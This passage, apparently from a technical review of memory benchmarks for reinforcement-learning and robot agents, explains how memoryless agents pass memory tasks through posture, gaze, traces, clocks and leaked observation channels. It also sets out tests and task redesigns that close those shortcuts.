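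Carvalho and Nolfi tested this explanation in two ways. They predicted the robot's destination with 84% accuracy from its position and direction 40 cm before the first junction. They also moved robots mid-trial to positions associated with a different destination. The reactive robot and the one without recurrent connections then went to the new destination in 98% of cases. This is strong evidence for the explanation because changing the position changed the choice.

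Position can hold a cue quite reliably, because the robot's reactions to the walls tend to return it to its usual line after small disturbances. The gaze clock can't correct itself this way because it has to represent a continuously growing quantity, so a gaze slightly too far along its path looks just like one that has been moving for slightly longer. The robot only needs to tell four cases apart, but it still sometimes confused them. When the signals were left then right, it turned left twice in 46.7% of trials.

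The robots with internal states used their positions in much the same way. Their internal states helped them approach the signals more consistently and cope with noise. Only the recurrent robot often recovered when Carvalho and Nolfi moved it, finding its original destination in 60% of cases. This fell to 20% if they held it in place for one second after the move, and to zero if they held it for three. An agent that has memory and passes a memory task may therefore be relying mainly on something other than its memory.

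Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, call this kind of solution "sensorimotor enrichment". Instead of building a richer internal representation, the agent acts so that its later observations contain the information it will need. They say that such solutions appear consistently when training rewards the outcome and leaves the robot free to find its own behaviour. Memory tasks in reinforcement learning usually train agents this way.

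Psychologists have a similar worry about rats. In a delayed non-matching-to-position task, a rat presses one lever, waits, and then must press the other. *Trial-unique, delayed nonmatching-to-location (TUNL)* describes a long-standing criticism that rats in the two-lever version may use "mediating behaviours" to bridge the delay, which reduces the demand on memory. The rat knows which lever will be correct as soon as it has pressed the first, so it can turn towards the other lever and stay there. In the matching version, where the first lever is also the correct one, it can wait in front of that lever. *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors* gives waiting by the lever as an example of a mediating strategy, and describes a task that discourages it by making rats poke their noses into a food trough during the delay.

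Rats seem to behave this way. *The BACHD Rat Model of Huntington Disease Shows Signs of Fronto-Striatal Dysfunction* compared ordinary rats with rats that model Huntington's disease. In the non-matching task, both groups strongly tended to shift their bodies towards the lever they later chose. At the longest delay, correct choices were associated with favouring the correct lever throughout the delay.

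This doesn't show that the rats' posture carried the information, because a rat that remembers the correct lever might still lean towards it in anticipation. To find out, one would have to move the rat during the delay, as Carvalho and Nolfi moved their robots, and see whether its choice changed.

Some evidence also suggests that rats can manage without much help from posture. The TUNL task uses many locations, so the rat can't tell in advance where the correct one will be, though it could still wait at the first location and then avoid it. Experimenters filmed rats under conditions meant to encourage such mediating behaviour and identified 18 candidate behaviours, of which only two gave a significant benefit. *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* describes rats that exceeded 80% correct on a delayed-response task with their heads fixed and their bodies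 loosely restrained, typically with a two-second delay during recordings. Posture probably helps rats on such tasks, but it is unlikely to be their only way of bridging a short delay.

### Where to look for leaks

An agent can also store a cue in its arrival time if its observations include a clock. Suppose the T-maze were always 100 steps long, the agent could stand still, and each observation showed the step number. The agent could pause for one step after a left hint and set off at once after a right hint. It would then reach the junction one step later in the first case, and could use the step number to choose which way to turn.

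Varying the corridor's length, as Sorokin and colleagues did, makes this much less useful. With lengths from 100 to 109 steps, a single pause would reveal the hint only if the agent arrived at the earliest or latest possible time. The agent would turn correctly in 55% of episodes and score about +0.85, compared with +0.5 for guessing.

The checklist below covers these routes as well as keeping the cue in view. A trace is a problem only if it differs between cues and reaches the agent's observation by the time of the decision, so traces that exist only in the simulator's internal state are harmless.

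| Where to look | How the cue could survive there | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| View | The cue itself, or a reflection or copy of it, remains visible | Can the agent see it from any position it can reach? |
| Gaze | The agent points its camera in a different direction for each cue | Can it keep that direction until the decision? |
| Pose | The agent stands or faces differently for each cue | Do all routes pass through the same position and direction before the decision? |
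| Objects moved | The agent moves, opens or collects different things for each cue | Are the changes still visible at the decision? |
| Trails | Footprints, scorch marks or gaps left by collected items show where the agent has been | How long do they last compared with the delay? |
| Status displays | Health, inventory, ammunition or recent reward depends on what the agent did after seeing the cue | Can the agent change the display before the cue disappears? |
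| Elapsed time | The agent arrives earlier or later depending on the cue | Do observations include a clock, or something that changes steadily, such as battery charge or daylight? |

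## How to test whether a task can be solved without memory

Finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard, but several tests help narrow down V_R, the score it would reach. A designer can run the easiest of them before training anything.

### Analysis on paper

The designer can start by listing the points at which the agent faces an ambiguous observation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, a set of nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, turn this into a measure called Task Memory Complexity (TMC). It is the smallest number of past observations that a policy must be able to consult in order to act optimally:

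TMC = min { k ≥ 0 : for some μ_k and some π, the policy π(a_t | o_t, μ_k(h_t), g) is optimal }

Here h_t is the history up to step t, g is the task's instruction, and μ_k is a rule that picks k earlier observations out of the history. Chen and colleagues sort tasks into three classes:

- M(0): the current observation is enough, so V_R equals V_H, the best score with the full history.
- M(1): the policy needs one past observation.
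- M(n): the policy needs two or more.

They determine TMC by listing the ambiguous decision points, finding the past events that resolve each one, and dropping duplicates, rather than by calculating it from the formula. In their task Put Back Block, the robot moves a block from one of four pads to the centre of the table, presses a button, and returns the block to its original pad. Once the block is in the centre, the robot needs one earlier observation to know which pad the block came from, so the task is M(1).

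Ten people working only from the written procedure matched the designers' labels on an average of 96% of tasks. This shows that others can follow the procedure, but they and the designers may all have had the same natural solution in mind.

Blocks Ranking Try shows how this can go wrong. The robot arranges three coloured blocks, presses a button to check the order, and tries again until the order is right. Chen and colleagues label the task M(n), because the robot has to keep track of the orders that have already failed. But a robot that always swaps the first two blocks, then the last two, and so on will go through all six possible orders:

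ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB → ACB → ABC

Each order has a fixed successor, so the robot can work out which order to try next from the one it sees, without remembering which have failed. It also has to know whether it has already checked the current order, but it could tell that from the position of its arm. If so, a reactive policy can solve the task. Of the eight policies that Chen and colleagues tested, the best on this task had no memory and succeeded in 37% of episodes, compared with 18% for their own memory-based policy.

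Even a correct label describes only optimal behaviour. Chen and colleagues define optimality by discounted return, so a slower policy is worse even if it always succeeds. Suppose an agent with memory finishes a task in 100 steps, while a reactive agent takes 110 because it detours to keep the cue in view. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, their returns are 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 and 0.99^110 ≈ 0.33. The task is not M(0), yet the reactive agent succeeds every time and gets about 90% of the best possible return.

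The formula also has a loophole when k ≥ 1, because the rule μ_k can use the whole history and encode information in which observation it picks. For example, it could encode three button presses by picking the third frame of the episode, provided the policy can tell early frames apart. Many M(n) tasks would then count as M(1). This doesn't affect the boundary between M(0) and M(1), which is the one that matters here, because an M(0) policy receives no past observations.

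Lei, Song and colleagues (2026) apply a similar analysis to subtasks in *RoboMemArena*. They call a subtask memory-dependent if the robot needs earlier information, not just the current observation, to infer how to carry it out. By their count, 104 of the benchmark's 151 subtasks (68.9%) are memory-dependent. If the score gives partial credit, a reactive agent can earn points on the other 47 without completing the subtasks that need memory.

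### The information gap

The information gap is the time from when the cue is last available to when the phase that depends on it starts. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for a benchmark of 90 tasks with a simulated robot arm. The benchmark is for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction.

In one family of tasks, the robot sees an object, waits, and must then touch the object of the same shape and colour. The wait is 1 to 5 steps in the short versions and 50 to 450 in the long ones. Cherepanov and colleagues take the length of the wait from the timings in the simulator's code, so they don't need to train an agent to measure it.

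| Information gap | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None, because the cue stays visible (reactive controls) | 10 |
| Undetermined, because it depends on how fast the robot acts | 10 |
| 0 steps | 15 |
| Above 0 and up to 16 steps | 27 |
| More than 16 steps | 28 |

The threshold of 16 comes from the longest fixed window of recent frames among the reviewed models. In the 28 tasks with gaps above 16, the cue has left even that model's window by the time the action phase begins. A task with a gap of zero can still need memory, because the cue may disappear just as the robot starts to act on it.

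The gap shows when the cue disappears, but not whether the agent can get the same information another way. Cherepanov and colleagues write that "a positive gap alone does not establish that a policy must fail", since correlated observations or embodied strategies might let it succeed. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that every memory-dependent task in the benchmark requires memory "by construction", but their results support the first, more cautious statement.

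In TakeItBack, the robot pushes a cube onto a target and then returns it to where it started. The starting point is never marked, and the task is not one of the ten reactive controls. Yet π0.5, a vision-language-action model without memory, succeeded in 77% and 81% of episodes in two training runs, choosing each action from a fresh image. Memory can therefore be necessary only for success rates above roughly 80%. Cherepanov and colleagues don't explain how the model did this, but the arm's position after the push may show which direction the cube came from.

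ShellGamePush shows another way to solve a memory task without memory. The robot sees which of three cups hides a ball and must push that cup once the ball is out of sight. The same two π0.5 models scored 93% and 95% when they planned eight actions from each image and carried out all eight before using a new image. When they replanned at every step, they scored 28% and 33%, about what guessing among three cups would give.

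The robot probably made a plan while the ball was visible and kept following it after the ball was hidden. By the time the robot looked again, its arm would already be moving towards the right cup. A list of planned actions is a form of short-term memory, so a baseline that uses one isn't strictly reactive.

The designer should also check everything the agent receives. In MIKASA-Robo-VLA, the software adds two diagnostic channels to every observation. On six of the tasks meant to require memory, one of these channels contains the answer at every step, even after the cue has disappeared. A policy that reads the whole observation therefore needs no memory on those tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend discarding results from any policy that received this channel, because the score doesn't show whether the policy used it. Their own baseline did not receive the channel.

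### Reading the choice from one observation

Some traces of the cue are hard to spot by eye. A designer who has recordings of successful episodes can look for these traces by training a simple classifier to predict the correct choice from a single observation at the moment of decision. If the classifier does much better than chance on recordings it was not trained on, the observations at that moment contain information about the cue.

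*T4CT* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot policies with memory, ran this test on seven of the nine RMBench tasks. The classifier received the camera images and joint positions from the first frame of each movement that was supposed to depend on memory.

| Task | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Put Back Block | 98% | 30% |
| Swap Blocks | 96% | 55% |
| Battery Try | 100% | 50% |
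| Blocks Ranking Try | 100% | 47% |
| Rearrange Blocks | 88% | 56% |
| Cover Blocks | 57% | 40% |
| Observe and Pick Up | 52% | 58% |

In Put Back Block, a single frame almost always revealed where the block should go, although Chen and colleagues label the task M(1). Na and colleagues attribute this to traces of the robot's own earlier actions. They argue that a policy still needs memory to leave these traces, noting that their trained policy never succeeded on this task when they kept erasing its memory. But that result shows only that their policy needed memory. The robot can see the original pad when it first picks up the block, so a reactive policy might leave a similar trace.

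The test can also miss traces because it covers only recorded behaviour. If a classifier does no better than chance, that rules out traces left by the demonstrator, but a reactive agent might still learn to leave some.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on which frame it is given. In RememberColor5, a coloured cube appears and vanishes, and the robot must then touch the cube of the same colour among five. Na and colleagues found that the classifier was only 20% accurate, which is chance, when the five cubes appeared. Two frames later it was 97% accurate, because the arm had started to move. A policy that remembered the colour for just those first frames could finish the task by continuing in the same direction.

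### Floor and ceiling

After these checks, the designer can train a reactive agent, whose score is the floor, and an agent given the missing information, whose score is the ceiling. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal.

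They illustrate this with a one-player version of the game Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. The agent can receive three different kinds of observation:

- whether its last shot hit
- a grid of all its past hits and misses
- the same grid with the ships' positions marked

An agent that sees only the result of its last shot can't tell where it has already fired, so its score is the floor. The most useful ceiling is the score of an agent that sees the grid of past shots. The grid contains everything a perfect memory could contribute, so this score estimates V_H.

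Marking the ships sets the ceiling too high. An agent that can see them never misses, but even an agent with perfect memory would sometimes miss, because the ships' positions were never in its observations. Using this ceiling would make perfect memory look inadequate.

In the Doom task, a suitable ceiling would be the score of a reactive agent that sees the column's colour in a corner of every image. This agent would still have to find items and avoid walls, but it wouldn't have to remember the colour or keep the column in view. The ceiling would be slightly too high, because an agent with memory has to spend time finding the column. If a reactive agent scores about as well without the coloured corner, the task has a shortcut.

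If both agents do badly, comparing them reveals little about memory. For instance, all eight policies scored zero on RMBench's Press Button task. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the button looking almost the same whether or not the robot has pressed it.

Comparing a reactive agent with a recurrent one can be a misleading way to test whether a task needs memory. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking robots, a common test in which researchers hide either the positions or the velocities of the robot's joints. They expected reactive agents that saw the full state to do best, but more often than not, recurrent agents with part of the state hidden did better.

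The recurrent agents can't have done better by recovering hidden information, because the reactive agents already had it. Something else about the recurrent network, such as how easily it learns, must have helped. So a recurrent agent's advantage over a reactive one isn't in itself evidence that a task requires memory. A safer test keeps the network the same and changes only the information it receives.

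### The chance level

The reactive agent's score also needs to be compared with chance, meaning the score of an agent that can carry out the task but has to guess the cue. Cherepanov and colleagues found that random actions succeeded only once in 4,500 episodes, because a robot arm moving at random almost never completes a task. If random actions were the baseline, even a competent agent that guessed would appear to remember the cue.

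If an agent chooses among k equally likely options, guessing succeeds with probability 1/k. Over n episodes, the expected number of successes is n/k, with a variance of n(1/k)(1 − 1/k). Cherepanov and colleagues tested π0.5 without memory on 14 tasks, running 20 episodes of each. Seven of the tasks involve this kind of choice.

| Options (k) | Tasks | Episodes | Successes expected from guessing | Actual successes |
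|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 20.0 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 60 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 20 | 3.3 | 4 |
| All | 7 | 140 | 35.3 | 33 |

The variances add up to 25.7, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1. The model's 33 successes are less than half a standard deviation below the expected number, so there is no sign that it used the cue.

Such a result has two possible explanations, however. The model may have handled the objects well but chosen among them at random, or it may have identified the right object more often than chance but failed to reach it. A robot that always identified the right object but completed the movement only a quarter of the time would average 35 successes in 140 episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

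A reactive control could show whether a model fails from poor memory or poor manipulation, but it has to test the same skills as the memory task. The ten controls in MIKASA-Robo-VLA involve intercepting a rolling ball or rotating a peg. The model succeeded in 40% and 5% of episodes on the two it attempted, which is little evidence of whether it can touch a chosen cube. A better control would be RememberColor5 with the coloured cube left on the table. If the model then touched the right cube in 90% of episodes, its 25% on the real task would be good evidence that it was guessing.

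The test also needs enough episodes to detect a shortcut that works only occasionally. Suppose an agent can use a shortcut in 10% of episodes and guesses among five options in the rest. It succeeds in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of episodes, compared with 20% for guessing. Over 20 episodes, that is an average of 5.6 successes instead of 4, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Even over 100 episodes, the agent's expected score would be only two standard deviations above chance.

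The scoring rule also affects the chance level. In MIKASA-Robo-VLA, an episode counts as a success if the robot meets the condition at any step. If a wrong choice doesn't end the episode and there is time for a second choice, an agent choosing among five options can succeed 40% of the time without the cue. *RecallFlow* (2026), which describes another set of robot memory tasks, avoids this by counting a trial as a success only if the first choice is correct.

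### Changing the cue or the memory

Scores alone don't show how an agent succeeds, but the designer can find out by changing one thing and seeing whether the agent's choice changes too. By moving their robots partway through a trial, Carvalho and Nolfi showed that the robots relied on position.

Na and colleagues ran a similar test on memory, using two policies on RememberColor5, both built on π0.5 with the same kind of memory added. They paused each policy when it had to choose a cube and replaced its memory with one from an episode with a different cue colour. They kept the images the same, along with the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. If the policy relies on its memory, it should now reach for the colour in the new memory.

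| | Standard training | T4CT |
|---|---|---|
| Cue colour readable from the memory | 97% | 97% |
| Reaches for the remembered colour, own memory | 39% | 96% |
| Reaches for the remembered colour, swapped memory | 16% | 95% |

Guessing among five cubes would be right 20% of the time. Both policies had the colour in memory, but only the T4CT policy consistently acted on it. Na and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard training method, which gives the policy a noisy copy of the correct action. This copy often reveals the right cube, so training does little to teach the policy to use its memory.

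Finding the cue in an agent's memory therefore does not show that the agent uses it. Beeching and colleagues had this kind of evidence for their Doom agent, whose internal states grouped by the colour of the column. Swapping those states between a red episode and a green one would have shown whether the agent's choices depended on them.

A simpler intervention is to erase the memory before each action. When Na and colleagues did this, the T4CT policy's average success fell from 85.6% to 33.2% on five MIKASA-Robo-VLA tasks, and from 78.4% to 1.3% on RMBench. These drops show that the policy depended on its memory, but the tasks may still be solvable without it. On TakeItBack, erasing the memory cut success from 98% to 54%, yet a version trained without memory reached 86%. The first policy had learned to rely on its memory and couldn't switch to another strategy without it.

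The effect of an intervention depends on what the agent relies on. The table shows the expected effects in a task such as the two-colour Doom room, once the agent has seen the column.

| Intervention | Agent relies on memory | Agent keeps the cue in view | Agent reads a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | No change | Falls to chance | No change until the trace fades |
| Erase the memory | Falls to chance, at least until it sees the cue again | No change | No change |
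| Swap the memory with one for the other cue | Follows the new memory | No change | No change |
| Move the agent or erase its marks | Little change | Looks for the cue again | Makes the wrong choice or guesses |

Real agents may mix these strategies, so interventions often have only partial effects. An intervention can also lower an agent's score by putting it in an unfamiliar situation. Testers can check for this with a control that should be harmless, such as swapping in a memory from another episode with the same cue. If that also lowers the score, some of the drop comes from the swap itself.

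The designer should also record where the agent looks, which takes little effort in a simulator. Suppose an agent in the Doom room picks the right colour 95% of the time. It could have a good but imperfect memory, or it could be a reactive agent that has the column in view for 90% of its pickups and guesses on the rest. To find out, the designer can split the pickups by whether the column was in the image. The reactive agent is right every time with the column in view and half the time without it, whereas an agent with memory should be about equally accurate in both cases.

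If the agent rarely picks anything up when the column is out of view, there may be too few cases to compare. The designer can then hide the column at random moments during testing.

### How strong a reactive baseline must be

A reactive agent's failure is only as informative as its chance of finding a successful policy, if one exists.

An agent's training method may prevent it from finding a way to solve the task without memory. The RMBench and MIKASA-Robo-VLA baselines learned by copying demonstrations. For MIKASA-Robo-VLA, the demonstrations came from programs that could read the simulator's internal state, so the programs did not need to watch the cue or leave a mark. A memoryless agent that copies these demonstrations learns the intended behaviour, and fails if that behaviour passes through ambiguous observations. To look for a solution that works without memory, the designer needs to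 train a reactive agent by trial and error.

The reward must then allow the agent to learn to keep the cue in view. In the Doom task, each pickup brings an immediate reward. If the only reward came at the end of a long episode, the agent might never learn that watching the column helped. Penalties can also prevent this kind of learning. MIKASA-Robo-VLA's training rewards include penalties for unnecessary movement, which would discourage a robot from marking its place, although such movements need not affect the final success rate.

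The designer can give the agent extra help, such as a small bonus for keeping the cue in view. This is fair because the question is whether a successful reactive policy exists, not whether an agent would find it unaided. The designer can also write a policy by hand, using the checklist of possible traces as a guide. For the two-lane T-maze, this would take one line of code.

The reactive agent should also have the same network size, tuning and training budget as the agent with memory. Otherwise it could fail because it is too small or hastily tuned, and the failure would look like a need for memory. On one of Tao and colleagues' walking tasks, results improved as they widened the network from 32 to 64 and then to 256 units per layer. In a maze task, agents generally did better when they learned from 256 copies of the environment at once instead of 64, with the same total amount of experience.

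Reactive agents may also need to be tuned separately. In Deverett and colleagues' timing task, a designer who tuned only the recurrent agent could have chosen the shorter stretches of experience. Those mainly harmed the feedforward agent, so the designer could have missed the gaze strategy. Tao and colleagues recommend fixing general settings for each task and tuning more specific ones, such as the learning rate, for each algorithm.

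To match two agents closely, a researcher can use the same network for both and erase one agent's memory before every action, in both training and testing. Na and colleagues did this for the memoryless version of their policy. *RecallFlow* also matches its policies closely by training them all on the same demonstrations, with the same number of updates on each task.

The designer should then check that the baseline can find a shortcut where one certainly exists. For the Doom task, this could be an open room in which the column never disappears. If the agent learns to watch the column there but fails in the redesigned room, its failure is much better evidence that the redesigned task requires memory than if it had been tested only in the redesigned room.

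Finally, a shortcut may turn up in only a few training runs. In Pednekar and colleagues' kitchen task, the agent without recurrence had a success rate of 8.3%. At that rate, three runs will all fail with probability 0.917³, or about 77%. With 30 runs, the number Tao and colleagues used for their main results, the probability falls to about 7%.

An average over 30 runs could hide one or two successes, so the designer should also look at the best run and retest that agent on new episodes to check that it wasn't just lucky.

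## How to redesign a task so that the cue must be remembered

If a reactive agent scores well above chance, the designer has to change the task. The agent may be looking at the cue when it chooses, or reading a trace it left while the cue was visible. Most changes block only one route, so designers usually have to combine several changes. Pleines (2023), in *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning in Endless Imperfect Information Games*, asks designers to minimise loopholes that hint at the past. Removing them all may be impossible, because some revealing details are essential to the task.

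### Taking the cue out of view

The most direct change is to remove the cue after a set time, as Sorokin and colleagues did with the column in Doom. The agent then cannot keep the cue in view, whatever the layout of the room.

The drawback is that some agents won't find the cue in time. If an agent misses it in a share m of episodes, it has to guess in those episodes even with perfect memory, so in a two-way choice it is right at most 1 − m/2 of the time. With m = 0.2 that limit is 90%, and a tester could easily mistake the missing 10% for forgetting. Starting the countdown only when the cue first enters the agent's view avoids this problem. Neither version deals with traces left while the cue was visible.

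Another option is to leave the cue in place and put a corridor between it and the choice. In MiniGrid Memory, a T-shaped grid world, the cue is an object in a room at the start of the corridor, and the agent must later turn towards the matching object at the junction. Cherepanov and colleagues tested their Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory on this task and gave the agent a view of 3 × 3 cells centred on itself. Two objects can then appear in the same observation only if they are within two cells of each other, so even a short corridor prevents the agent from seeing the cue and the objects at the junction together.

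A larger view weakens this guarantee. An agent that sees six cells ahead can see both ends of a six-cell corridor unless something blocks the line of sight, so the designer also has to check whether the simulator lets the agent see through walls. In a grid world, a short program can check every combination of position and direction and list those in which the cue and a choice are both visible. A 41 × 41 grid has 1,681 cells and the agent can face four ways, so there are at most 6,724 combinations.

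MiniHack's *Memento* tasks have a similar layout. The cue is the type of a sleeping monster, and a corridor leads from it to a fork with two or four paths. One path leads to a creature that the agent can kill for a reward of +1, and the others end in an invisible trap that gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The task description includes short and long corridors but doesn't give the size of the agent's view. If the agent received a map of the whole level with the monster still on it, it could see the cue from the fork even with the long corridor.

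In the four-path version, an agent that guesses earns ¼ − ¾ = −0.5 on average, but an agent that never enters a path earns 0, provided there is no penalty for waiting. The best reactive agent may therefore stand still, and a tester who used −0.5 as the baseline would wrongly conclude that it had remembered something.

Narrowing the field of view is less reliable. The memory versions of several Procgen video games show only the area around the agent, but Pleines notes that some levels of Maze and Heist are small enough to fit inside this view. In Miner, the agent digs through dirt, so the missing dirt shows where it has been.

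In an open room like the one in Doom, narrowing the view can't stop the agent from watching the cue. The agent can stand so that the item it wants is directly between itself and the column, and even a very narrow view then includes both, unless the item is tall enough to hide the column. The agent only loses time getting into position. Agents with memory also lose time, because they see fewer items and have to remember more about where things are. The score then depends on memory for places as well as memory for the cue.

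### Keeping the cue out of the agent's posture

In the road-sign problem, the robot could pass the test by drifting towards the correct side, because the position of the correct arm was predictable in advance. The designer can prevent this by showing the choices only after the delay and in random places. In the RememberColor tasks of MIKASA-Robo-VLA, for example, the cubes to choose from appear only after the cue has gone, so the robot has no cube to move towards before then.

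Presenting the choices late and in random positions stops the agent's posture from pointing at the answer, but the posture can still encode the cue. Suppose a robot moves its arm to the left after a red cube and to the right after a green one. When the choices appear, it reads the position of its arm and reaches for the cube of the corresponding colour, wherever it is. A rat is unlikely to invent such a code, but reinforcement learning could produce one because the code earns reward. The designer therefore also needs to prevent the agent from setting its posture or reset the posture afterwards.

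Freezing the agent while the cue is visible stops it from turning, moving or marking anything differently for different cues, because its actions have no effect. Cherepanov and colleagues do this in some MIKASA-Robo-VLA tasks, where the interface freezes the robot's actions during the cue or the wait. The freeze must last until the cue is gone, since even one free step with the cue in view lets the agent start moving in a direction that depends on the cue. The task must also cancel any plan the agent made during the freeze. Otherwise, a robot that plans eight actions at a time could carry the answer into the next eight steps, as one did in the shell game.

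Freezing the agent also makes the task easier. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent stands still while dancers perform one after another, and must then walk to the one that performed a particular dance. It points out that a separate recurrent network could read all the dances and pass a fixed summary to the policy, which would then need no memory of its own. The whole system would still remember the dances, but it would not have to act or decide what to look at while storing information, and would never have to update what it had stored.

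Experimenters train animals to hold their eyes still. In an oculomotor delayed-response task, a monkey keeps its gaze on a central spot while a light flashes somewhere around it and throughout the delay that follows. When the central spot disappears, the monkey looks at the place where the light was. A trial doesn't count if the monkey's gaze strays. The same rule would stop an agent in Deverett and colleagues' timing task from tracking time by moving its gaze along a path, because it would have to keep looking at the central cross.

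A fixation rule has to allow some tolerance, which a trained agent could use to record the cue. If the permitted area is a few pixels wide, the agent can rest its gaze at the left edge for one cue and at the right edge for another. The designer should make the tolerance smaller than the smallest shift the agent can detect, or freeze the gaze, which is easy in a simulator. Fixation still allows the agent to move the rest of its body.

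Alternatively, the designer can let the agent move freely and reset its pose after the cue disappears. Pleines describes a maze task in which the agent finds an apple, is moved to a random position, and has to find the apple again. This relocation was part of a test of spatial memory, but it would also erase a cue stored in the agent's position. Similarly, a real robot arm could return to a home position before the choices appear.

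A reset must include everything the agent could have set differently, such as its direction, camera angle and grip, and any objects it has moved. A small random shift isn't enough. If the agent stands two metres to the left for red and two metres to the right for green, its position still reveals the colour after a shift of up to half a metre. A full reset causes an abrupt jump that has nothing to do with the task, and even an agent with good memory may then need time to work out where it is.

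### Hiding other signals and varying the delay

Health, rewards and inventories can reveal the cue or store it, so designers often remove them from the observation. A distinctive sky or wall can also help an agent store the cue, because it shows the agent which way it is facing, and the agent can then use a particular direction to stand for the cue. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work which found that agents in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, could exploit the background image of the sky and so needed less memory.

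Removing such signals has side effects. Without landmarks, an agent may get lost and do badly for reasons unrelated to the cue. Without a health display, it can't tell when it needs an item urgently, and future reward is harder for a learning algorithm to predict. A person playing the same game would usually have both landmarks and a health display.

Varying the delay stops the agent from relying on a fixed sequence of movements that ends in the right place at the right time. Some MIKASA-Robo-VLA tasks draw a new delay at each reset. The shortest delay must be longer than any action plan the agent can make in advance, or some episodes will still be solvable by carrying out such a plan.

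A variable delay is weaker protection against an agent that can see a clock. Suppose the length of a T-maze corridor takes one of n equally likely values, and the agent pauses for d steps under one cue but not under the other. From its arrival time, it can choose correctly in a share

½ + d/(2n)

of episodes, for d up to n. With ten possible lengths, a one-step pause gains little, but a pause of ten steps gives 100%. The designer would have to vary the delay by much more than the agent can afford to wait. It is simpler to remove the clock or to have the environment set the pace.

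### The two-colour task for learning from recordings

The Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory, or RATE, learns only from recorded episodes. It processes each episode in segments and passes a small set of memory vectors from one segment to the next. To test it, Cherepanov and colleagues adapted the version of the two-colour task in which the column disappears after step 45. Their room has no inner walls, and in the recordings the agent always starts at the same place, halfway between the column and the nearest wall, facing the column. Every recording therefore begins with the cue in view, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

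The 5,000 recordings, each 90 steps long, came from a demonstrator agent of the type Beeching and colleagues had used. It was trained in a room where the column never disappeared, so it had little need to use its recurrent layer to remember the colour. It may have learned to watch the column instead, as Sorokin and colleagues' reactive agent did.

If so, it would have lost track of the colour soon after step 45. The second half of each recording would show the agent looking for a column that no longer exists and picking up items of either colour. A model that copied this behaviour would learn to choose at random whenever the column was out of sight, even if it remembered the colour perfectly. It might also learn to keep turning towards the empty centre of the room.

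The reported rewards don't show whether the demonstrator remembered the colour. The average was 4.46 per recording, of which 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 came from surviving. In this version a wrong item reduces health but not reward, so the remaining 2.66 came from about 2.7 matching items per recording. The demonstrator could have collected most of them before the column disappeared. Comparing the share of matching items before and after step 45 would show whether it remembered, but Cherepanov and colleagues give only the total.

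OracleDT, a transformer that receives the column's colour as an extra input, provides a useful upper bound on performance. In episodes of up to 2,100 steps, it was compared with RATE and with a plain Decision Transformer, which sees only a fixed window of recent steps.

| Model | Average reward | Red column | Green column |
|---|---|---|---|
| OracleDT, told the colour | 56.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| RATE | 41.5 | 38.2 | 44.7 |
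| Decision Transformer | 24.8 | 7.2 | 42.3 |

OracleDT did about equally well with both colours, so it evidently learned from the recordings to match items to a known colour. But it could have learned this from the first 45 steps of each recording, so its success doesn't show that the demonstrator remembered anything.

The Decision Transformer strongly preferred green, which its average score alone doesn't show. An agent that always chose green, and collected items as well as OracleDT, would earn about 57 in green episodes and roughly nothing in red ones, for an average of about 28. The Decision Transformer averaged close to that, at 24.8, which suggests that it usually defaulted to green once the column had left its window.

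This version may also reveal rewards that Cherepanov and colleagues meant to withhold. Their agents don't see health or rewards in the observation, but the models receive a number called the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. In the recordings, the difference between two successive values is the reward received between them. When such a model acts, it normally starts with a target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so its input would show whether the last item was the right colour. The Decision Transformer's low score in red episodes suggests that it made little use of this information, but a better model might use it more. Keeping the target constant would remove the information during testing, although the model would still have trained with it.

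### How Memory Gym built and checked its tasks

Memory Gym is a set of three tasks that combine several of these changes. The abstract of *Memory Gym*, the first paper about the set, describes the tasks as "believed to be unsolvable by memory-less agents".

In Mortar Mayhem, the agent is frozen while ten commands appear one at a time. Each command is to move to a neighbouring tile or stay put. The agent must then carry out the commands in order, and a mistake ends the episode. With nine options per command, there are up to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible lists. Storing one takes almost 32 bits, so the agent would find it hard to encode the list in its posture even if it could move while the commands appeared. An agent that guessed each command would complete about 0.125 commands on average.

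In Mystery Path, the agent has to cross a 7 × 7 grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it returns to the start and loses any information it had stored in its position. It must remember from its own attempts which tiles were safe and where it fell.

Searing Spotlights takes place in a room with moving spotlights that harm the agent. The room is fully lit at first but goes dark within a few steps. The agent then has to work out where it is from its earlier position and its own movements while it collects a coin and finds the exit.

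Pleines and colleagues checked the tasks by training four simple agents: one without memory, two that saw the last 4 or 16 frames, and one without memory that received the current step number. They began with easier versions, including one of Mortar Mayhem that kept all ten commands in view. There, the agent without memory was ineffective, and the agents that saw 4 and 16 frames completed nearly 5 and 8 commands, respectively. The agent with the step number completed 9.5. By default, every command takes the same number of steps, so an agent can tell from the step number which command is due. With the commands in view, the agent only had to remember how far it had got, and the step number almost entirely replaced that memory. Varying the time per command, which the software allows, would make the step number less useful.

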